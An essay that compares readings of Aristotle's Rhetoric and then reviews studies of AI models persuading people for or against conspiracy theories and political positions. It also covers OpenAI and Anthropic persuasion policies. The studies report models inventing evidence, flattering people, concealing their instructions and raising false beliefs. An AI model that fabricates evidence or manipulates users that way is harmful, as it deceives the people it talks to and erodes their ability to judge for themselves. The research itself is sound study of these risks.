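Aristotle may have included these arguments only so that speakers could expose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this innocent explanation and points to a parallel in dialectic, where Aristotle covers sound arguments in the *Topics* and fallacious ones in the *Sophistical Refutations*. The explanation also fits the fact that he often shows what is wrong with a fallacy when he presents it. For example, he says Orestes' two claims may not justify the act when combined, since Orestes has left out who should do the killing.

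The next chapter, II.25, is even better evidence. A prosecutor usually has to argue from what is likely, so a defendant can always object that likely things sometimes don't happen. Jurors then tend to conclude that the charge is improbable, or that they cannot decide it. Aristotle calls this false reasoning, because jurors ought to consider what is likely as well as what is certain. He says the defendant must show that the charge is *unlikely*. He is plainly correcting a mistake, although he also mentions that defendants can gain an advantage from it.

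Two remarks in II.24 fit the innocent explanation less well. Stringing together short conclusions, such as "some he saved-others he avenged-the Greeks he freed", makes a speaker seem to have proved something new, and Aristotle calls this technique "useful" for producing the effect of real reasoning. On the fallacy of treating a whole as the same as its parts, he tells the speaker to argue in whichever direction "better suits your purpose" (trans. Roberts).

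Dow concedes that Aristotle seems to be recommending these fallacies, unless he means only that this is how to argue unsoundly if one is going to. A manual for casino staff might likewise say "deal from the bottom of the pack while the players are looking at their drinks" to help staff catch cheats. The grammar allows this conditional reading, but it works at best for II.24. Aristotle gives the same kind of advice in the chapters on praise and legal evidence, where he is not cataloguing fallacies.

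The last fallacy in II.24 is the most revealing. A weak man on trial for assault argues that he was unlikely to attack anyone. A strong man on the same charge argues that he was unlikely to do it because he would have known that everyone would suspect him. Aristotle says this is what people mean by making the worse argument seem the better, and that they were right to object when the sophist Protagoras offered to teach it. He calls the training a fraud. But he also says that this false kind of probability has a place "in no art except Rhetoric and Eristic" (eristic is argument for the sake of winning). This strongly supports the neutral reading, since Aristotle condemns the practice and still assigns it to the art. Opponents of that reading can reply that he is only reporting where people meet such arguments, but this is less convincing because he has just explained how to construct one.

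### How Dow fits fallacies into an art of proof

Fallacies are a more serious problem for the proof reading. Dow answers that a listener taken in by a fallacy believes that the conclusion follows from the premises. This belief is false, but if we count it as one more premise, the rest of the listener's reasoning is correct. For example, Demades' audience believed that the war came after Demosthenes' policy, and that if it did, the policy caused it. Anyone who holds both beliefs ought to blame Demosthenes. Since Dow already allows speakers to argue from premises that are false but acceptable to the audience, he can allow this one too.

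But the same repair works for every bad argument that convinces anybody. People who are persuaded by an argument generally think it is a good one, so there is always a belief of this kind to add. The demand for good reasoning then excludes almost nothing. On a related point, a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it hard to state a general criterion that separates real enthymemes from apparent ones, or apparent ones from things that do not even look like enthymemes. The reviewer wishes Dow had supplied such a criterion or shown why none is possible.

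One of the nine fallacies makes the second boundary especially hard to draw. A prosecutor angrily describes a crime in lurid detail without proving that the defendant committed it. Aristotle counts this as an apparent enthymeme because the hearers infer guilt from it. But if jurors can infer guilt from a prosecutor's rage, they can also infer innocence from a child's tears, reasoning that nobody so well loved could be a thief. Dow would need to exclude the tears on the ground that they are irrelevant to the charge, whereas the prosecutor is at least describing the crime. That distinction seems reasonable, but it makes his standard depend mostly on relevance and very little on the quality of the reasoning.

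Wörner (2016), in *How Deceptive are Rhetorical Arguments from Signs or Likelihoods?*, suggests that the problem comes partly from treating every apparent enthymeme as a deception. He thinks some scholars are too strict in calling an enthymeme a fallacy unless its conclusion follows necessarily, since certainty is rare in this subject, and he prefers to grade arguments by how reasonable they are. He also doubts that Aristotle's lists of good and bad arguments in II.23 and II.24 are as separate as they look. The list in II.23 supports this doubt, since it includes the argument that a man must be innocent because he could have chosen a better course than the one his accusers allege, which Aristotle immediately calls fallacious.

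Grading arguments in this way justifies some of those in II.24. In an example from I.2, a man's fast breathing is a reason to suspect a fever, though not proof of one. But grading does not justify the pun about the mouse. It also does not excuse a speaker who presents a weak reason as conclusive, because he misleads people about the strength of his evidence.

### Praise for things nobody meant to do

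In I.9, Aristotle tells speakers to treat a person's qualities as identical to the ones closest to them (1367a32–b7). They should praise a rash man as brave and an extravagant man as generous, and attack a cautious man as cold-blooded and treacherous. Aristotle himself says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that rashness does resemble courage and extravagance does resemble generosity.

But he then recommends the relabelling because it supports what Roberts translates as a "misleading inference". If a man runs into danger needlessly, the audience will suppose that he would do so all the more in a noble cause. Aristotle does not believe this, since he says in the *Ethics* that rash men are eager before the danger comes and hang back once it arrives. A little later in *Rhetoric* I.9 he says that if an audience admires some quality, "we must say that our hero has that quality", whether the audience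 is Scythians, Spartans or philosophers, but he does not add that the hero ought to have it.

Aristotle next advises speakers to present the fine things their subject did by accident as if he had chosen them, since a good man does fine things by choice (1367b22–27). If there are enough of them, people will take them as a sign of virtue. The connection between virtue and choice is central to Aristotle's ethics, but Hill observes that he does not make it in this chapter until he explains how to pass off accidents as choices.

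Ryan sets such passages aside as technical, but Hill replies that the part that alternates between doctrine and technique makes up nearly half the chapter. This is a difficulty for the view that the art itself serves virtue.

Eckart Schütrumpf takes the harshest view. Dow reports that Schütrumpf includes the advice about coincidences in a list of "morally questionable tricks" and calls it "direct instructions to lie". The list also includes II.24 and a remark in II.21 (1395a8–10) about stating something as a universal truth when it is not one. Dow reads the remark in II.21 as only advice on putting a point forcefully, and notes that Aristotle confines the device to the beginning of a speech or the summing-up after the proof.

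Dow thinks the advice about coincidences can also be read charitably. Aristotle may mean only that a speaker need not check whether every good deed in a long series was deliberate. Or he may have in mind deeds whose motives nobody can establish, in which case the speaker gives his subject the benefit of the doubt. Either would be unobjectionable, but Aristotle says the speaker should take coincidences and chance events as chosen, which suggests the speaker knows they were not. Dow accepts that this is an instruction and tests his own theory against the uncharitable reading.

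### Helen and the hospital

Dow imagines a speaker who praises a woman named Helen for her compassion and cites her many visits to sick people in hospital. The speaker knows, but does not mention, that on several of these visits she was collecting debts from people who just happened to be ill.

The speech still meets Dow's conditions for giving proper grounds. The audience has no reason to doubt that Helen went to the hospital, so it accepts the premise on the speaker's word. Frequent visits to the sick are a good, though not conclusive, reason to think someone compassionate. A listener who concludes that Helen is compassionate has judged well on the evidence he was given. Dow grants that the speaker has deceived the listener, and that this is objectionable by Aristotle's standards as well as ours, but he holds that the speaker is still practising rhetoric.

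Compassionate people visit the sick, Helen visits the sick, and so Helen is compassionate. Dow does not discuss the fact that this argument has the same form as the one about the well-dressed man who roams about at night, which Aristotle classes as a fallacy. Dow is right that the argument about Helen can still give a good reason to think her compassionate, particularly if she has made twenty visits and not two. Wörner's idea of grading arguments explains how it can be both a fallacy and a good reason.

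The case is uncomfortable because the reason is good only while the listener does not know about the debts. If he found out, he would change his mind, but he would not find any mistake in his earlier reasoning. The speaker relied on him to reason well, whereas a song in Helen's honour would have given him nothing to reason about.

The example also shows that Dow's conditions permit outright lies. The audience accepts Helen's hospital visits on the speaker's word, so it would accept them just as readily if she had never been near the hospital. Dow's conditions exclude distraction, but they allow any lie that is relevant and plausible, including some that are worse than the deception in Helen's case.

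This makes the advice about coincidences a poor test between the neutral reading and the proof reading. A neutralist says an expert should notice a string of coincidences because it will persuade people. Dow says it will persuade them by giving them a reason. He thinks the passage causes trouble only for more idealised accounts of the art, such as T. H. Irwin's, and he seems to be right.

### Arguing about the law from either end

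I.15 covers evidence that exists before the speaker starts work, and most of its advice addresses both sides of a dispute. If the written law is against the speaker, Aristotle tells him to appeal to the unwritten law, which never changes, and to quote Antigone, who buried her brother in defiance of the king. He should also say that when jurors swear to give their honest opinion, they are promising not to follow the letter of the law slavishly. If the written law is on his side, he should say that the oath only protects jurors from perjury if they misunderstand the law, and he can add that a city that does not use its laws might as well not have any.

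Aristotle's advice on witnesses, contracts and oaths follows the same pattern. A speaker without witnesses should argue that probabilities, unlike witnesses, cannot be bribed. If he has witnesses, he should point out that they can be put on trial and probabilities cannot. He should call a contract a kind of law if it helps his case. If it hurts, he should say that the judge's duty is to ask what is just, whatever a document may say. The advice on oaths is the most brazen. A speaker whose present oath contradicts an earlier one should argue that perjury depends on intention, but if his opponent has done the same, he should call him an enemy of society.

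As with the contrary rules about rare and plentiful goods in I.7, much of this advice is less cynical than it looks. Aristotle believes the argument for looking beyond the letter of the law. In I.13 he says that fairness means considering what the lawgiver meant, and not only what he said. Courts also have good reasons to stick to the law. Jurors who hear the arguments from both sides are better placed to decide than jurors who hear neither, and nobody has deceived them. The proof reading can easily accept these passages.

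The advice on law is a bigger problem for the virtue reading, because Aristotle makes the choice of argument depend on whether the law helps the speaker, not on whether it is just. A supporter could reply that a good speaker has already chosen the just side and will need arguments for it whether or not the law supports it. This is possible, and a conscientious lawyer might use the chapter this way, but Aristotle does not say so.

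The advice about torture is harder to defend, because Aristotle says which side he thinks is right. If testimony under torture helps the speaker, he should call it the only infallible kind of evidence. If it hurts him, Aristotle says, he can reply with "what is true of torture of every kind alike", that people under it lie as often as they tell the truth. So Aristotle is advising one of the two speakers to assert something he considers false. Dow's standard permits this too, since Athenian jurors did regard such testimony as good evidence. They would be reasoning properly from a premise that Aristotle knew to be wrong, in a trial that might end in someone's execution.

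### Prejudice, and making the jury laugh

Some advice in Book III seems to break even the rule against distraction. In III.14, Aristotle says that a speaker does not always want the jury's full attention, which is why speakers often try to make jurors laugh. He advises a speaker who wants to distract them to suggest that the matter is trivial, unpleasant or irrelevant to them. He also advises a defendant to deal with any prejudice against himself at the start of his speech, but a prosecutor to stir up that prejudice at the end, so that the jurors remember it.

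Aristotle then remarks that "all this has nothing to do with the speech itself", and that it is necessary only because hearers are weak-minded and listen to things beside the point. He adds that people with bad cases like long introductions, since they do better talking about anything but the facts. Dow cites this passage as evidence that Aristotle still holds the view of I.1. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dow's book argues that set pieces are useful in a speech's introduction and closing but not in the proof. On this reading, Aristotle teaches his students some tricks of the trade while warning them that these do not belong to the art.

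If so, a technique is not necessarily part of rhetoric just because Aristotle teaches it. This weakens the simplest argument for the neutral reading, that the art must be unscrupulous because the treatise is full of unscrupulous advice. It weakens one of Dow's arguments just as much, because he infers from the contents of Book II that arousing emotion can be a way of giving proof.

III.15 is about slander and how to answer it. The accused can deny the charge, call the act a mistake, or slander his accuser in return. The playwright Sophocles, accused of trembling to make himself look old, replied that he could not help it and would rather not be eighty. Aristotle also suggests denouncing slander itself for raising false issues and showing that the accuser lacks confidence in his case. He makes nearly the same complaint himself in I.1, but here he offers it as something useful to say in court.

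Aristotle's advice for the slanderer includes the methods he calls both skilful and unscrupulous. One is to list several of a man's good qualities and then attack the single bad one "that really bears on the question". The praise makes the attack look fair. Such slander is relevant, so neither Dow nor Rapp would have to exclude it, and Aristotle can call it skilful without contradicting what he says in I.1. Another method is to choose the worse of two possible motives. When Diomedes picked Odysseus as his companion, he may have wanted the best man available or someone too feeble to be a rival. The second explanation is relevant and may even be true, but choosing it because it does more damage is not honest.

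### Whether a limit that allows deception is ethical

Wörner quotes Kant's complaint that the orator's art deserves no respect, because it moves people "like machines" to judgements that lose all their weight when they reflect calmly. The complaint helps show what Dow's standard achieves. Nobody has moved Helen's admirers like machines, since they could reflect calmly at length and still think her compassionate. But Kant also objected to speakers who use other people's weaknesses for their own purposes, and Dow's standard does not prevent that when the weakness is ignorance of the debts.

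A rule against distraction still has some moral value. A juror who reasons correctly from a lie has at least judged the case itself, and he can correct himself if someone exposes the lie. The opponent in a trial has every reason to expose it, but a speaker at a ceremony usually has no opponent. This makes the advice on praise in I.9 more worrying than the advice on law in I.15, although less is at stake.

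That is a reason for a city to want the rule, but it does not make the rule an ethical standard for speakers, because the rule does not forbid lying. A bookkeeper who correctly adds up forged invoices meets a standard of bookkeeping but not of honesty. Dow does not claim that the rule is an ethical one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his statement that Aristotle's art keeps its "moral neutrality" while obeying epistemic norms, which are norms about what counts as a good ground for belief. The limit is better called epistemic than ethical. Aristotle's objection to lying is in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that falsehood is in itself base and blameworthy, and it applies to Helen's eulogist however skilful he is.

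The table compares the three readings on these passages. In it, the virtue reading is the claim that the art itself serves virtue. The passages do not count against Self's weaker claim, that a wise person would use the art best, because that claim puts no limit on what the art contains.

| Passage | Neutral reading | Virtue reading | Proof reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| II.24: how to construct fallacies | Easily | With strain: only as training for exposing them | With strain: the audience's belief that the argument is good has to count as a premise |
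| I.9: call the rash man brave | Easily | Not at all | With strain: Aristotle himself calls the inference misleading |
| I.9: present coincidences as chosen | Easily | Not at all | Easily, if the art permits deception |
| I.15: argue for or against the written law | Easily | With strain: the advice depends on what helps, not on what is just | Easily: both sides give relevant reasons |
| I.15: call torture infallible or worthless | Easily | Not at all | Easily, if the art permits deception |
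| III.14: distract the jury | With strain: Aristotle says this has nothing to do with the speech | With strain: only as a concession to weak hearers | With strain: it fits his remark but not his decision to give the advice |
| III.15: skilful and unscrupulous slander | Easily | Not at all | Easily where the slander is relevant, otherwise with strain |

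## Experiments on AI models that argue for either side

Aristotle's advice on the written law assumes that one trained speaker could argue either side. This is hard to test on people, who usually argue better for a side they believe in. It is easier to test on AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a researcher can give the same model opposite instructions and compare the results.

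Such experiments can't settle what Aristotle meant, but they provide evidence about factual claims his interpreters rely on. Two of these claims are that the same ability serves true and false conclusions, and that true conclusions are nevertheless easier to argue for. A model that argued better for true conclusions would not refute the neutral reading, because Aristotle attributes that advantage to the facts and not to the art. The experiments also help show whether successful persuasion works through relevant claims, as the reading that centers rhetoric on proof requires of the art.

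### One model with opposite instructions

The most direct test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, had a text conversation (typically five to ten minutes) with a model that argued for or against it, and rated it again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

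The researchers compared the two directions with each other. They had no control group, because earlier studies had found that people hardly changed their minds without a persuasive conversation. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
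| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about equally far in either direction. The newer models were not perfectly even, but each could move people either way. This is roughly what one would expect on the neutral reading.

When the researchers told a seventh model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. Unlike the other models, it usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 lacked the ability to argue for the theory.

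Although the averages were equal, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory made many people take it a little more seriously, while arguing against it made a smaller number more or less give it up. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a mock social media post. Many more were willing to post against the theory after hearing the case against it, but hearing the case for it had much less effect on what they would post, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

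### When the truth has an advantage

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, asked people questions with right answers and paid them for answering correctly. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two options each, on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

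People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%. Claude was therefore better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading, as one would expect if both draw on the same ability.

People working alone got 30% of the questions wrong, so the 12-point rise means Claude corrected about two fifths of those errors. The 15-point fall was larger, but it came out of the 70% they got right, so Claude reversed only about a fifth of those answers. This rough calculation assumes that nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, but it suggests that arguing for the truth gave Claude a considerable advantage.

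Why did it have one here and not, on average, with the conspiracy theories? *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) offers a likely explanation. In four experiments, people answered 30 puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

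In the first experiment, 123 students finished with a puzzle they had been very unsure about, and GPT-4.5 always disagreed with their answer. It won over 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. This advantage grew with people's confidence in their own answer, from about one percentage point among those who had been 50% sure to about 17 points among those who had been 90% sure.

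Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were confident in the right answer and would not change their minds. Costello and colleagues had chosen undecided people, so their study should have found little or no advantage on average. If this explanation is correct, the truth is easier to argue for mainly because some of the audience already knows it. That is less reassuring than Aristotle's version, since people most need speeches about questions they have not yet decided.

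Still, some falsehoods seem harder to argue for. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the starter would reach half its ten-day size on day five, rather than the correct day nine, it gave up the false position in 54% of conversations. Across all the puzzles, the models gave up in 8% of conversations about false answers and in only one of 1,467 about true ones.

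GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although by then the researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle and several others. In that experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people on the last puzzle when the advisers were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between being right and being wrong was smaller for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. If it is real, more skilful speakers depend less on being right. That would be a problem for Aristotle's defence of rhetoric, which relies on the idea that better speakers on all sides will lead to better decisions.

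### What training for persuasion did to accuracy

A speaker can also argue for a defensible conclusion with false premises. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Most of these issues have no agreed right answer, so the study measured the accuracy of the premises, not the conclusions.

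The researchers tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. This made its claims about five percentage points more accurate but did not make the model more persuasive. In the second, a separate model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade the person most, and the system sent that one. For two versions of Llama, an openly available model, this added 2.3 points to the effect on opinion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

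The researchers also tested eight different instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to give a lot of facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

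The study gives some evidence that lying does not help a model persuade people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Models that made more claims persuaded more people, but once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, they found no sign that the false ones helped. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

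A newer result supports this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same fact-heavy instruction to a later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in conversations with 1,500 British adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who received no information about the chatbot, and 95.7% of the chatbot's claims across the whole experiment were accurate. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which the earlier models had been especially persuasive and measured change without a comparison group that had no conversation. But a model can evidently be both very persuasive and almost always accurate, so the trade-off that Hackenburg and colleagues found was probably a weakness of the models they tested.

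Accurate premises do not guarantee a true conclusion, however. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction made little difference when it argued against conspiracy theories, but reduced its effect by roughly two thirds when it argued for them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which it did not really argue for the theory, often because it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's.

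It managed this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Dow's imaginary speaker does the same when praising Helen's hospital visits without mentioning the debts she was collecting. A rule that each individual claim must be truthful therefore favours true conclusions, but a persuader can follow it and still mislead people.

### Relevant claims, or something else?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which part of a conversation changes people's minds. They recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had a model argue against it. In the first of two experiments, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

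The ordinary version of the conversation reduced conspiracy belief by 10.9 points. The effect did not detectably change when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, halved the length of its replies, or told it to inform rather than persuade. But when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction fell to 3.8 points. In those conversations, the model told more stories and talked more about the harm that conspiracy beliefs do to other people. In the second experiment, a single personalized message had about four fifths of the effect of a whole conversation.

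The first experiment could detect only fairly large differences, of about six points or more, so the other features may have had smaller effects. It also tested only arguments against conspiracy theories. But its results agree with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on facts and evidence, and together the two studies are good evidence that these models change opinions mostly through statements relevant to the question.

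A claim can be relevant to a question and still be false. One participant in the conspiracy experiments was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and the participant became 99% sure. Real evidence of such spraying would be an excellent reason to believe the theory, so the conversation, like the potter's invented insult, could satisfy both Dow's standard and Rapp's. The finding that AI persuasion works through relevant claims therefore fits the proof reading, but the relevance of those claims does little to protect people from being misled.

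Some evidence points to other influences. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics in their conversations and found that the models succeeded more often when they flattered people. This held even when the flattery came in the model's first message, before people had shown any sign of agreeing. The result fits Plato's view of rhetoric as a form of flattery, but it is only a correlation. GPT-5 flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 did and was still very persuasive. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders. Such words can mislead people even if every sentence is relevant.

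Trust in the speaker also matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some people the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation, including the order to hide its purpose. This cut the same chatbot's effect from about 13 points to 6.3. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made no difference, since nearly everyone already knew. This drop seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where a warning about the AI's aim had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also revealed the concealment, and people reasonably give less weight to evidence from someone hiding a motive. This fits Garver's point that an audience can't recognise a sophist by his techniques, since people became much warier only when they learned the chatbot's purpose.

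Facts may also matter less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested, among other things, whether models could get people to sign real petitions. Providing information helped change attitudes, but there was no sign that it helped change behaviour, and a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. Aristotle's assembly was voting on what to do, so experiments that measure only opinions may overstate how much argument matters there.

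### What an Athenian court had and these experiments lack

Most of these experiments paid people to have a short conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, a second group had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

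The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no measure, support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by one percentage point in the hidden-persuasion group and by 21 points after the single conversation. The hidden persuasion seems to have had less effect mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the people in that group never encountered a mention of basic income. So laboratory results probably exaggerate how much a chatbot can persuade people who are asking it about something else. They may be a better guide to a trial or an assembly, where the audience has come to listen to speeches on a set question.

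Most of the studies also measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues measured them again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Costello and colleagues did no such follow-up for their conspiracy experiments, because they corrected the false claims before participants left.

Those corrections are the closest this research comes to an opposing speaker. After a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a warning that it might have lied, and a second model then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemical spraying ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case *against* their theory also received a correction, but it did not undo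 the effect. Honest arguments therefore seem to keep more of their effect after a reply than dishonest ones do.

This result fits Aristotle's expectation that the truth will win when both sides have capable speakers. But the second model had advantages that no Athenian litigant had. It spoke last, it had the first model's secret instructions, and the researchers had already told the audience to expect lies. A fairer test would give two equally capable models equal time on opposite sides, with neither side's honesty known in advance.

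Equal ability matters because a human opponent might not be enough to counter an AI model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared several recent models with human persuaders, including professional political canvassers, in 16,088 text conversations. The models changed political attitudes more than the experts did. The experts and models did not argue against each other in front of the same listener, so the study does not show who would win a debate. But it suggests that a citizen who answered an AI-written case without help would start at a disadvantage.

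People can also learn to distrust a bad adviser, but mainly if somebody tells them when it has been wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser gave people four wrong answers in a row and then argued for a fifth. It persuaded 21% of those who had learned the right answer after each conversation and 48% of those who had not. Jurors usually get no such feedback, because nobody tells them after the vote whether the defendant committed the crime.

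## What each reading asks of those who build, use and regulate persuasive AI

A company whose model can argue either side of a question has to decide which requests the model should carry out. Scholars developed the three readings to explain Aristotle, so their consequences for AI are inferences. On the neutral reading, a company may build the ability to persuade, and whoever chooses a bad use is to blame for it. On the proof reading, the model should offer people only considerations that bear on the question, whatever cause it is arguing for. On the third reading, which makes virtue part of the art, the model or the person running it must also judge whether the cause deserves support.

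Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control. A user asks a chatbot for two speeches, one for and one against. She then asks for a version of the speech in favour aimed at frightened tenants. Finally, she asks the chatbot to make up a statistic about evictions.

### Speeches for and against

The neutral reading and the proof reading both allow the pair of speeches. One speech might argue that rent control lets people stay near their jobs and their children's schools, and the other that it will lead landlords to build fewer homes. Each gives relevant reasons, and a user who reads both can see more clearly how things stand. This was one of Aristotle's reasons for learning to argue either side. His ban on persuading people of what is base still applies to the user. She is the one who breaks it if she concludes that rent control would harm the city but gives the speech in favour anyway because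 a campaign is paying her.

If the art itself serves virtue, the chatbot has to work out whether rent control would be good for this city, which is a lot to ask when well-informed and decent people disagree about it. It could write the speech for the worse side as an exercise, but not for her to deliver. A mistake about which side is worse would matter more than a single orator's, because the same model would refuse to help the same side in every city. Self's weaker claim, that a wise person makes the best use of rhetoric, avoids the problem by leaving the judgement to the user.

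OpenAI also leaves it to the user. Its Model Spec, last updated in October 2026, publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should be objective by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. It should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) gave an example close to rent control. If a user wants an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should write it without objecting that the limit would hold back growth. It should even write a case for Stalin as a good leader, while noting that his regime killed millions.

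OpenAI rules out some causes because they are so bad. Its model should refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS, even an accurate one. A neutralist can accept this as the company's decision about how to use the art, much as politics directs generalship. The refusal also shows that judging causes is practical when nearly everyone agrees about them, which is not the case with rent control.

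Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. Despite that emphasis, in the January 2026 version Anthropic asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, and by default to keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself. This is close to Aristotle's decent speaker, who learns to argue both sides, but he then speaks for only one, while Claude would write both speeches and let the user choose.

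### A version for frightened tenants

Aristotle defines fear in *Rhetoric* II.5 as pain at the thought of a destructive or painful evil close at hand. He adds that fear makes people deliberate, since nobody deliberates about a hopeless situation. A speech that frightens tenants could therefore help them think about the vote.

Suppose a speech warns tenants whose leases end in the spring that their rent may rise by a third, as rents on their street just have, and explains that the measure would cap the increase. The tenants fear something real that the vote would affect, so Dow could count their fear as a reason to vote for the measure. If the speech instead describes a family sleeping in the snow to tenants whose buildings the measure does not cover, they may be just as frightened, but their fear gives them no reason to think the measure would protect them.

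The proof reading allows the warning about the spring and excludes the family in the snow. A thoroughly neutral expert would write whichever version worked better and leave the user to decide whether to frighten people. A virtuous speaker would want to know whether a decent person in the tenants' position would be afraid, and whether rent control would help them.

Of the current rules, Anthropic's are the closest to the proof reading. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's ability to reason. The relevance requirement resembles the Areopagus's rule against speaking outside the subject. The accuracy requirement has no counterpart in Dow's conditions. Anthropic adds, as a rough test, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude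 would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The user could apply the same test by asking herself whether she would tell the tenants that she had ordered a version for frightened people.

OpenAI was stricter about political messages in the 2025 version of its Spec, which includes three relevant examples:

- A user wants social media posts that will turn young British adults against the government by dwelling on their economic anxieties. The model should refuse, and can offer posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience.
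- A user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse, but can offer a persuasive letter that is not aimed at him personally.
- A parent of young daughters, who is leaning towards one candidate, asks the model to change their mind. The model can give general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to the parent's interests, but not persuasion tailored to the parent.

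OpenAI included the last rule because anyone could otherwise evade the policy by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Judging by the example about young British adults, the model would probably refuse the version for frightened tenants even if their fear was well founded. The 2026 revision probably made little difference to this. Mowshowitz finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and reports that the company's "red lines", which include a ban on using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, are unchanged.

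Aristotle would have found the refusal odd, because he thinks a speaker has to start from what a particular audience believes and feels. An organiser who talks to tenants about their rent is also addressing one group's economic anxieties, and few people would call that manipulation. Rent control is meant to address those anxieties, whereas the neighbour's insecurities have nothing to do with the mayor's record. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance about difficult cases, and the tenants would make a better example than most of them.

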